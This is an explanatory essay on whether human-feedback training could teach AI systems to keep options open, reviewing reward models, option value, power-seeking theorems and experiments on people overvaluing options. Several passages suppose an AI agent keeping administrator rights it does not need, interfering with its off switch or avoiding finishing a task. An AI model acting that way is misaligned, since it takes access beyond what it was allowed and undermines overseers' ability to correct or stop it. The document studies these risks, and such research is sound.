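# Whether human feedback implicitly rewards keeping options open

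## What does it mean for human feedback to reward keeping options open?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of which of two answers or actions is better. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success, such as giving helpful advice or replying with tact. These judgements reflect people's tastes, which might include a preference for keeping options open. For example, a person may favour an answer that leaves the matter undecided, a plan that can be reversed, or an assistant that gathers more than it needs before acting. If people favour such things more than they are worth, training on their choices could teach the system to do the same. In the worst case, the system could acquire a general tendency to preserve its own freedom of action.

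### From a rater's choice to a trained system

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to continue text and trains it on worked examples until it answers questions. People then compare answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on their choices. Finally, the first model, called the policy, produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

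A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, sees a request and two answers and picks one, sometimes marking on a scale how much better it is. Developers often reduce these judgments to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert notes that both answers may be wrong, and the winner is only better than the other answer shown. When several raters judge the same pair, the developer must also combine their judgments, a step that Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats as a separate design decision.

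The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(score of winner − score of loser) over all the pairs. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

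Because only the gap between two answers' scores counts, a score has no natural zero and no unit of benefit. If raters pick the more cautious of two answers 55 times in 100, the fitted gap is about 0.2, whether every rater finds caution slightly better or a small majority always wants it and the rest never do. A policy that only maximised its score would give the cautious answer every time. In practice, developers penalise the policy for drifting too far from the starting model, so its behaviour ends up somewhere between the starting model's and constant caution, but a mild leaning among raters can still become a strong one in the policy.

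Human ratings are now one of several training signals. Where a program can check the result (the sum is correct, the software passes its tests), developers prefer to use one, because a fixed check is cheap to run and harder to fool than a learned score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, but acknowledges that this is mostly difficult for open-ended helpfulness. Developers still use a learned reward model there, though the labels behind it may come from another AI. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a language model reads a written principle and chooses which of two answers fits it better. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy with little bias, and AI labels as consistent but prone to systematic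 bias.

How much human and AI feedback goes into the latest models is not public. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes Claude models ranking possible responses to make training data, while the system card that Anthropic published on 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers. Other training material also shapes behaviour. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas had reduced its misbehaviour to zero in a test of autonomous action. So if a current model keeps its options open, human raters are one of many possible causes.

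### What an option is worth

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, after learning more, instead of committing now. Suppose that A will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chance, and that B is worth 45 for certain. Someone who must choose today should take A, which has an expected value of 50. Someone who can first find out what A is worth will take A if it is worth 100 and B if it is worth 0, for an expected value of 72.5 (half of 100 plus half of 45). Being able to wait is therefore worth 22.5, and waiting is a mistake if it reduces the payoff by more than that.

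The entire 22.5 comes from the chance that the news changes the choice. Suppose that, instead of perfect knowledge, we have a test that gives the right verdict on A 80% of the time. A is then worth 80 in expectation after a good verdict and 20 after a bad one, when B is the better pick. The expected value of choosing after the test is 62.5, so the option is worth only 12.5. If the test is right only 55% of the time, the option is worth nothing, because A is worth as much as B even after a bad verdict.

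Preferring to keep options open is therefore not a mistake in itself. A rater who prefers the assistant that asks which of two bank accounts the user meant before moving any money probably values the option correctly. The hypothesis requires raters to overvalue open options, as subjects in some behavioural experiments do, for example by treating an option worth 22.5 as if it were worth 30. So a count of how often raters choose the cautious answer is weak evidence on its own. Testing the hypothesis also requires an estimate of what the caution was worth in those cases, which is usually harder to get.

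### Which behaviour, and whose options

Suppose an AI agent has to free up space on a company's server. It could report that some of the older folders are perhaps no longer needed, which doesn't commit it to anything. This is hedging, which means using wording that expresses doubt or declines to choose. It could also say that good storage management involves many considerations. This expresses no doubt, but it is vague because it makes a general claim where a specific one was wanted. Both responses avoid commitment in words. The agent could instead show a preference for reversible action by moving the folders to an archive rather than deleting them. It could also gather information before it acts, such as which projects are still live, or resources, such as administrator rights it may not need.

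Raters could easily like one of these and dislike another. Evidence that people like balanced, noncommittal answers about politics has no obvious bearing on whether they would approve of the administrator rights.

It also matters whose options are kept open. The archive preserves the company's options, while administrator rights that the agent keeps after the job preserve the agent's own. A vague report is ambiguous, since it may leave the reader free to decide or may only protect the system from being wrong. The user's and the system's interests can conflict, most plainly over the off switch, which is an option for the user but ends all of the system's options when used. A system that had learned to protect the user's options would leave the switch alone, whereas one that had learned to protect its own would have a reason to interfere with it. Feedback that favours "reversibility" could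 in principle produce either system, depending on how the policy generalises from it.

### Three links

Three conditions must hold for human feedback to produce a drive to keep options open, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. Raters must favour keeping options open more than it deserves, the reward model must learn that preference, and the policy must generalise it beyond the cases it was trained on.

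The raters may have no such bias, or may even reward confident answers that deserved a caveat. The meaning of "beyond its worth" also depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. If raters extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, an excess is whatever the designers would not have endorsed. If their choices are evidence about some fact, an excess is an error about that fact. But if raters are a representative sample of the public with authority to decide how the system behaves, no outside standard determines what is excessive, although their choices could still serve them badly by their own standards. Most of the hypothesis's appeal depends on one of the first two readings.

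The reward model is trained only on text and raters' judgments. It may miss a subtle preference in noisy data, exaggerate it, or instead learn to reward something that happens to accompany it, such as length. However, Lambert lists flattery of the user, long-windedness and undue weight on an answer's opening words among the biases in preference data, and warns that such biases pass easily to the final model. A reward model might also favour vague answers when its raters did not, because of how it was fitted to the data.

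The easiest thing for the policy to learn is a turn of phrase, such as opening every reply with "it depends". This verbal habit falls short of an instrumental drive, which is a general tendency to seek widely useful means, such as options, resources or continued operation, across many tasks. A system might even come to seek these means for their own sake, as a terminal goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts a small-scale case of this, an experiment in which an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring chests when placed where keys were plentiful. A learned reward that mixes what a situation delivers with what it makes possible would be another way for a system to come to seek means for their own sake.

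Thorstad doubts that large language models would repeat the agent's mistake, since any of them can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. He also observes that many of the known examples depend on very simple systems. The second point is stronger, because being able to explain an error is weak evidence that a person or model won't make it.

### The same behaviour without any bias

A much better-known argument for expecting systems to keep their options open does not depend on human raters. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain means are useful for almost any final goal. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps its options open. Bostrom called such means convergent, and the claim is known as instrumental convergence. It would apply even without human feedback, for example to a system whose only reward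 came from a program checking sums.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two inner states, and the agent can move back and forth between them. In the right room it can also stay in either state, but in the left room it can stay in only one.

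If an assignment of rewards makes the left room the best choice, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes the right room the best choice. Some assignments favour the right room both before and after the swap, because a room where the agent can stay may yield more reward than one it can occupy only every other step. So among all the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, going right is optimal in at least as many as going left. The general result covers any pair of actions where the futures available after one contain a relabelled copy of the futures available after the other, provided that the agent cannot reach either region by a third route. It holds at every discount rate.

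Their measure of power makes the link with option value visible:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and E averages over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and a place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. The same arithmetic explains why waiting was worthwhile in the example with A and B.

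But unlike the chooser in that example, who did not know what A was worth, the agent in the theorem knows exactly what it wants. Only the observer is uncertain about the agent's goal. No agent in the model needs to value having options. Each heads for its favourite place, and more of the possible favourites are behind the door on the right.

Turner and colleagues prove a related result for agents that maximise long-run average reward. It applies to many more environments and implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when shutdown is a dead end. In the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards to final situations make it better to dodge the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the real score. The theorems are limited to optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent can see everything. "Most" also counts every reshuffling of rewards as equally likely, and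 Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not pick rewards at random. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

Two philosophers have questioned how well the theorems predict real behaviour. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds some truth in the older argument but notes that in many situations no available action gives clearly more power than another, so the tendency yields no prediction. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. For example, money would help with most of his own goals, but he does not rob banks. He also objects to drawing conclusions from how many goals favour an option. If the single shutdown state were replaced with a large network of trivial inner states, such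 as counting sheep, the same reasoning would imply that most goals favour entering the network and never leaving. That objection seems strong against any forecast based on the count alone, but it does not affect the simpler point that an agent with a long task usually does better if it can keep working.

The two explanations make different predictions, so it may be possible to tell them apart. In the classic form of RLHF for chat, the episode ends once the reward model scores a whole answer, so the policy has no later move in which to use an option it kept. If such a policy hedges too much, instrumental convergence is a poor explanation, and the raters or the reward model are more likely causes. But when an agent works on a server for hours, extra access might help it finish. A more informative test for such an agent is a task in which extra access cannot help. An agent that sought access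 only to finish its task would not take it. If the agent took the access anyway, researchers would need to run the same test on an otherwise identical agent trained without human ratings before blaming the raters.

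## Do people value open options beyond what the options are worth?

Economists worked out in the 1970s when an option is worth keeping open, and psychologists have since tested whether people keep options open longer than they should. A typical experiment lets someone keep an alternative at a cost. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, they can estimate what the alternative is worth and see whether the person overpays for it. But the people in these experiments were managing their own options, and a rater usually judges an answer meant for someone else.

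### When it pays to wait

The economic argument began with two papers on land projects that nobody can undo, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that even a planner who does not mind risk will approve such projects too often if they replace every uncertain benefit with its average, because the averages leave out the option value of waiting.

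The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that a planner could clear for farming now, or keep for a while and then reconsider. The farm's income is known, but the forest's future worth depends on, say, whether its plants hold valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest yields 320 in total if they do and 60 if they don't, while clearing it late yields 140 either way. A planner who waits to find out will therefore get 320 or 140, rather than the 320 or 60 from committing to preserve the forest for good. Waiting is never worse than permanent preservation, though clearing the forest at once may be best if the farm would earn enough in the meantime. The expected gain from waiting, compared with the better of the two immediate commitments, is called the quasi-option value.

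The value of waiting depends on the decision being irreversible, the benefits being uncertain, and some news arriving before the second decision. Delay can do irreversible damage too, as it may with global warming. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, add that the original proofs covered only all-or-nothing projects or benefits that rise linearly. Other economists had found exceptions for projects of variable size, which Narain and colleagues consider rare in practice. There are few estimates of how much waiting is worth. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth.

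Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, approached the matter through menus. Suppose that someone must pick a restaurant today and a dish tomorrow, and that tomorrow they are equally likely to be in a mood for fish or for steak. The dish that suits the mood is worth 10 to them and the other dish is worth 4. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 7 on average, as is one that serves only steak, but a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. In general, the value of a menu A is

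V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where s is a possible mood, p(s) is its probability, u(x, s) is the worth of dish x in that mood, and the maximum is over the dishes on the menu. Kreps started from preferences between menus. He assumed that a person finds a menu at least as good as any part of it, but may like a combined menu better than either of its halves. With a further consistency condition, such a person chooses as if they were unsure of their own future tastes.

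If the restaurant that serves both dishes adds porridge, worth 3 in either mood, the menu is still worth 10. An option that nobody would ever take is worth nothing, so paying for one is a clear sign of valuing options beyond their worth. The formula also implies that a longer menu is never worse, because it ignores the effort of reading the menu and choosing. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* extends the theory to people who would rather have fewer options, such as a dieter who prefers a restaurant without cake.

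### Paying to keep doors open

The best-known experiments on whether people overvalue open options are in *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004). Subjects played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room where every click paid a random amount of a few cents. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, though the players did not know this. For some players, the doors were permanent. For the rest, a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 clicks without a visit, but a single click on it before then restored it to full size.

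Players with permanent doors switched rooms 7.5 times on average, and players with vanishing doors switched 16.7 times. The best plan was to choose any room and stay there. Because they switched, players with permanent doors earned 8% less than they would have under that plan, and players with vanishing doors earned 14% less.

Some of that switching was sensible, because players had to try the rooms to learn that they were equally good. So in a second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks each, Shin and Ariely gave some players a full practice round and told others that the three averages were identical. The information reduced switching a little, but vanishing doors still increased it by a similar amount. Players with vanishing doors also made more visits in which they entered a room, clicked once and went straight back. Such a visit uses three clicks for only one payment, and it teaches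 the player very little. These visits were rare in both groups, at 0.36 per player with vanishing doors and 0.07 with permanent ones.

In a third experiment, with 86 people, some players also paid 3 cents in cash for each switch. They switched somewhat less than the others, but players with vanishing doors still switched 13.3 times on average, against 5.4 for players with permanent doors. By Shin and Ariely's list of payoffs, the rooms in that experiment paid 10 cents a click, so the fee raised the cost of a switch by less than a third, although they describe it as doubling the cost.

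The fourth experiment comes closest to separating a bias from good sense. The 91 players had rooms that paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average. Some players whose doors could vanish were able to bring a lost door back by pressing a button, which cost 0, 6 or 30 cents. When the button is free, losing a door has no consequences, so the game is equivalent to one with permanent doors. Yet players with the free button switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for players who could not bring doors back. The price of the button made no reliable difference. Shin and Ariely conclude that players mainly wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of seeing an option disappear, and cared less about the flexibility it gave them.

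Option value cannot explain the result with the free button unless the players doubted the button would work. But the key comparison involved only about 40 people and is the part of the work that most needs repeating.

### Is it a mistake?

Later studies have repeated the basic result several times. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms paid the same on average, players with vanishing doors kept four to six doors to the end. When the averages ranged from 1 to 5 points, they kept one to three. Each group had only eight people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but people seem to let most bad options go when they can tell which ones are bad.

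Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, argue that keeping options open is sensible. They had 63 students play slot machines in three imaginary casinos. In a casino whose machines were said to be stable, students whose rooms could close switched 8.9 times on average, against 5.5 for students whose rooms stayed open. The difference was much larger in a casino where, according to rumour, a machine paid less the longer one played it, which is a good reason to keep other options open. But some of the difference remained in the casino where machines supposedly improved with use, even though the best plan there was to settle on one. Neth and colleagues reply that options in real life aren't guaranteed to stay good, so a habit of keeping a few others may serve people well even if it hurts their results in a laboratory game.

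*Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018), the largest of these studies, recruited 400 people online for one experiment and 300 for another. Players divided 50 clicks among six options, which were either permanent or expired after 15 clicks without being chosen. Switching had no separate penalty, so players who chose a poor option to keep it available gave up only the higher payoff of a better one. Navarro and colleagues compared the players with a simple learning program that updates its estimate of each option after every payoff and chooses each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. When the options were permanent, people chose about as well as the program. When options could expire, people typically had three or four left at the end, compared with one or two for the program.

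Keeping extra options lowered the players' scores. In the games where payoffs did not drift over time, people with permanent options ended up choosing one of the two best options 96% of the time in the first experiment and 93% in the second. With expiring options, both figures fell to 82%. The program also did worse when options could expire, but people's performance dropped more. Playing the game three times reduced the number of options people kept, though never to the program's level. People became steadily more likely to return to an option as its counter ran down, starting long before they were in any danger of losing it.

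Navarro and colleagues do not treat their program as a standard of perfect play, and they suggest that people who know they plan poorly may reasonably keep more options than they can see a use for. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't explain why people would work to save a door they could reopen for free. On balance, the door games show that people do value open options beyond what the options are worth, most strongly when the alternatives look alike and less so when some are plainly worse than others.

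### Wanting to be able to change one's mind

Being able to reverse a decision can also make people like their choice less, an effect they fail to foresee. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught photography to 64 Harvard students, each of whom made two prints and gave one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final. A few days later, the students whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than those who could still swap. Only one student swapped. Another group, asked to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

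Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people start making the best of an outcome only once they can't change it. A buyer who can still return a tiny sports car keeps noticing how cramped it is, and learns to enjoy how snug it is only once they can't return it.

The students whose choice was final may have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second study, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and then chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The students learned only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster. Fifteen minutes later, only those who could not exchange their poster ranked it higher than before. The researchers also described both versions of the study to other people, and most said they would rather take part in the one that allowed exchanges.

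Only 25 students in the first study and 29 in the second reported how they actually felt, and both differences narrowly passed the usual statistical threshold. It is also reasonable to want the right to exchange a poster, since one might later find something better for the wall. People's mistake, if they make one, is to assume that this right has no downside.

A survey about water quality in an Iowa lake is consistent with the laboratory results. According to the OECD chapter, it asked 158 people what they would pay for improvements now, when waiting a year would let them learn more about the benefits. The estimated cost of committing early was more than 75% of their average willingness to pay. People evidently want substantial compensation for committing, but nobody knows what the extra year's information would have been worth to them, so the survey isn't evidence that they overvalue keeping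 the option open.

### Choice, information and money for their own sake

Some experiments test whether people still want an option when the reason for wanting it is removed. *The Lure of Choice* (Bown, Read and Summers, 2003) found that people were drawn to alternatives that led to a further choice, even when that choice could not improve their outcome. By Kreps's formula, such a choice is worth nothing. In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), people faced options that won or lost money and could either choose for themselves or delegate the decision to an adviser. They kept the decision more often than they should have if they only wanted the most money. They overvalued making the decision themselves, which is different from valuing a long menu.

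People can also value information beyond what it is worth. In *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information* (1998), Bastardi and Shafir described decisions to people who would have made the same choice whatever a missing fact turned out to be. Many still preferred to wait for the fact and then based their decision on it, which distorted their choice. Navarro and colleagues, summarising research on trial-and-error learning tasks, write that people usually prefer information but that several kinds of problem produce other patterns.

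In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Christopher Hsee and his colleagues found that people would work longer for more points even when the larger number of points got them an ice cream they liked less. In their later study, *Overearning* (2013), people could listen to music or put up with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates, which they had to eat on the spot or leave behind. Those who earned chocolates quickly earned far more than they ate. Like the artificial agent that collected keys and ignored the chests, they kept gathering something after it had stopped being useful. Hsee and colleagues attribute this to mindless accumulation, in which people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. That is different from wanting flexibility, which the spare chocolates could not provide because people had to leave them behind.

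### When more options do harm

A separate line of research suggests that people can have too many options. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in a supermarket, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. About 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display went on to buy jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the small one.

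This famous result does not hold in general. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, with large differences between studies. To explain those differences, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman concluded in *Choice Overload* (2015) that more options do harm when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, when people don't know what they want, and when people aim to decide with little effort. The effect also depends on whether someone is picking a single item or only comparing one assortment with another. Anyone who bases a prediction on choice overload therefore has to show that the conditions for it hold.

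Choice overload does not contradict the results of the door games. Navarro and colleagues doubted that overload explained their players' poor choices, because six options are just as hard to keep track of when they are permanent. The threat of losing an option made people choose badly.

People can want more options and still do worse with them because they judge a set of options before they choose from it. At that point, another jam looks like another chance of finding a good one, much as in Kreps's formula. The effort of comparing 24 jams and the doubts about the 23 not chosen come later. The students in Gilbert and Ebert's study made a similar error when they predicted that being able to swap prints would not affect how much they liked them. People might correct the error if they learned from each disappointment, but someone who leaves a large display without buying jam has little reason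 to think the number of jams was the cause.

### From choosing to rating

A paid annotator compares two answers in a few minutes, for a user they will probably never meet, and does not live with the result. Some of the causes of the behavior seen in the experiments should therefore be weaker for annotators. If people keep options open mainly because they hate to watch one disappear, annotators should not feel this when an answer leaves out some restaurants, because they never had those options and lose nothing. They might feel it when an answer visibly destroys something, as when an agent proposes to erase a folder. An experimenter could test this by having one person judge another's moves in the door game, which none of the door studies did.

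Other differences between rating and these experiments could make raters overvalue options more than the players did. Players in the door game paid for every switch out of their own earnings and still overspent. A rater who prefers the answer that preserves more options gives up nothing to keep them, even if the user will have to. Navarro's players saw their score after each game and learned to let more options go, whereas a rater seldom finds out how an answer worked. The only thing raters spend is reading time, which favours short answers. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these influences.

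Raters also have good reason to prefer a list when they don't know what the user needs. Suppose someone asks which laptop to buy without mentioning a budget or purpose. If half of the people who ask this want a light machine and half want a cheap one, an answer that covers both is worth more than an answer that recommends only one type, so a rater who picks the longer answer is right. The same preference would be excessive if the user had already said that only price matters.

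Research on flexibility and research on overload lead to opposite predictions about how raters will judge an answer that lists many options. Suppose a user asks how to start learning Spanish, and one answer recommends a single course while another lists twelve. If raters value open options for their own sake, they should prefer the list of twelve, and like it no less when it includes courses the user would never take. If they respond as overloaded shoppers do, they should prefer the single recommendation, especially since people who ask this question often don't know what they want and can't easily compare courses.

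The jam experiment suggests that both predictions could come true, for different people. The rater compares one list with another, like a shopper deciding which display to visit, while the user has to choose from the list. Training on the rater's judgement could therefore produce answers that look generous but are hard to use. To test this, researchers could show the same pairs of answers to raters and to users who must pick a course. One answer in each pair would include extra courses that are clearly wrong for the user. Both answers would need to have the same length and layout, since raters may simply like the look of a list. By Kreps's standard, raters who preferred the padded list would be overvaluing options, and researchers could tell from the users' choices whether the padding did any harm.

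In all these experiments, the options belong to the person choosing, or the person at least controls them for the length of a game. Users who rate answers in their own conversations are in a similar position, so the findings apply better to them than to paid annotators. But the findings give no reason to expect users or annotators to approve of an assistant that collects options for itself, such as administrator rights it does not need. The subjects who gave up money to keep control of a decision might well object to such an assistant.

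## Do raters judge what an action makes possible as well as what it achieves?

When an agent acts in steps, as a robot or game character does, raters often watch two short clips and pick the better one. A clip usually stops before the task is finished, so an option the agent has kept open may not have helped it yet. Raters who judge only what happened in the clip would give the agent no credit for that option, but raters who also consider the position the agent ends up in might.

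### Partial return and regret

Most methods that learn from such comparisons assume that raters look only at what happened. Each step brings some reward by the rater's standards, the sum of these rewards is the clip's partial return, and the rater tends to pick the clip with the larger sum:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(partial return of A − partial return of B)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Assmus, Zhang and Ying note in *SP3O* (2026) that most research in the field has made this assumption.

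Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call the shortfall regret. When chance plays no part,

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

V*(start) is the state value where the clip begins, meaning the most reward the agent could still collect from there, and V*(end) is the state value where the clip ends. Perfect behaviour has zero regret, and every mistake adds to it.

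Their example is a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is already about to crash but swerves away with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first clip, because nothing bad has happened in it yet. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash −100. The first car starts with a state value of 0 and ends at −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts at −5, because a scrape is the best outcome still possible. It receives the −5 and ends at 0, so its regret is zero. Because regret is measured from the start value, a rater who uses it doesn't blame the second driver for trouble that came before the clip.

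When luck affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues score each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins.

The two formulas agree when both clips start from the same situation and run to the end of the task, again assuming that chance plays no part. A rater who compares two complete answers to one request is roughly in this position, so the difference between the formulas matters mainly for agents that act in steps and for conversations that continue after the rated answer.

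### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who rated clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the trip. Any other move earned −1 on white road and −2 on brick. A coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted another 1. Coins stayed in place after the van collected them, but they could at best cancel the penalty for the move.

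Knox and colleagues expressed the payoffs in dollars and told subjects that the aim was to maximise the van's financial result. Each subject drove the van on practice maps that taught one or two rules at a time, then made two trips on the map used for the ratings. Subjects then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to missing it, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

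Suppose the van is eight moves from the destination along white road, so the most it can still earn is 43. In one clip, it makes three moves towards the destination. It loses 3 and can still earn 46, so its regret is zero. In the other clip, it moves away onto a coin, back off it and onto it again. It loses only 1 but ends nine moves away with 42 still to earn, so its regret is 2. The partial return formula gives an 88% chance that a rater picks the coin clip, while the regret formula gives an 88% chance that the rater picks the clip where the van moves towards the destination.

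Knox and colleagues scored each formula by its average loss on answers they had not used to fit it. The loss for each answer is −log of the probability the formula gave to the subject's actual choice, so lower is better. Giving every clip a 50% chance scores 0.69, while partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but neither formula predicted individual choices well.

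A second test isolates the effect of where the van ends up. The researchers took pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, −1 in one set and −2 in another. In both sets, subjects still tended to prefer the clip with the larger gain in state value, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). This is the more convincing result because differences in what the van earned during the clips can't explain it.

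Knox and colleagues also proved that ratings based purely on partial return would leave out important information about the reward. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change the difference in partial return between two clips of equal length, so such ratings can't distinguish a reward of −1 per move from a reward of +1. If a program learned +1, its best policy would be to keep driving and never deliver. An agent could therefore learn to avoid finishing even if no rater wanted it to keep running.

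### Good prospects are not the same as open options

The subjects cared where the van ended up, but that doesn't show that they valued having options. State value rises when the van gets closer to the destination or further from a sheep, and neither has much to do with how many routes are open. A van one move from the destination on a road with no turnings has a higher state value than a van at a crossroads further back. Closing every route except the best one doesn't change V*, just as adding porridge that nobody would order didn't change the value of Kreps's menu. A rater who followed the regret formula perfectly would therefore value options at exactly what they are worth, whereas the hypothesis needs raters to overvalue them.

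A perfect planner also had no reason to wait for new information in this task, because the map and payoffs were fixed and known. But Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to spot, and someone who can't find it may sensibly prefer a position with several decent routes. The ratings could therefore reflect some preference for keeping options open. Researchers could check by comparing clips that have equal regret but leave the van with different numbers of good routes. They could start with the ratings that Knox and colleagues have published.

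The researchers also told the subjects what everything was worth. Someone rating an agent on a company's server has no list of payoffs and must guess what an archived folder or a set of administrator rights will be worth next month. The experiment is good evidence that people take prospects into account when they know them, but it doesn't show how well they judge prospects they have to estimate. The van also had no interests apart from its owner's, so nobody in the study had to decide whether to approve of an agent that kept options for itself.

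### Rewards as messages

People also seem to judge the quality of an action when they give rewards one at a time. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two expectations a teacher might have of a learner. A teacher who expects the learner to collect as much reward as possible should arrange the rewards so that the desired behaviour brings the most reward in the long run. A teacher who expects the learner to treat each reward as a comment on its action can praise right actions and punish wrong ones. In a virtual animal-training task designed to separate the two, people's feedback fitted the second expectation better, both when they judged isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) came to the same conclusion.

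A rater who approves when an agent backs up some files before deleting them is probably saying that the backup was right at that moment. The rater may not value backups for their own sake, but a system that learned the approval as a reward for backups might keep making them. Similarly, someone who praises a dog for each step towards the door doesn't want the dog to step back and forth to earn more praise.

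The review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes work by Thomaz and Breazeal, who noticed that trainers sometimes used negative feedback to mean both that the agent's last action was bad and that the agent should now put things right. They programmed a simulated cook to respond to negative feedback by undoing its last action, and it learned to bake a cake with fewer attempts and fewer failures. This works only for actions the agent can undo, so people who teach by correcting mistakes have a practical reason to favour reversible actions. The cake experiment did not test whether they do.

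### What raters believe about the agent

The regret formula scores a clip as if the best possible continuation will follow, which the agent may be unable to carry out. Assmus and colleagues assume instead that raters extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace the perfect agent in the formula with whatever agent the rater imagines. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from the edge. The cliff road is better only if the car steers perfectly.

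The researchers then tested whether such beliefs affect people's ratings. Before rating simulated driving, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car saved time and the other left more room for error. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group, using only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

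Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen person who saw the crash would have a more cautious average than a randomly chosen person who saw good driving about 65% of the time. Neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no video. The effect is small, and its size in ordinary rating is uncertain because the result covers only very confident answers.

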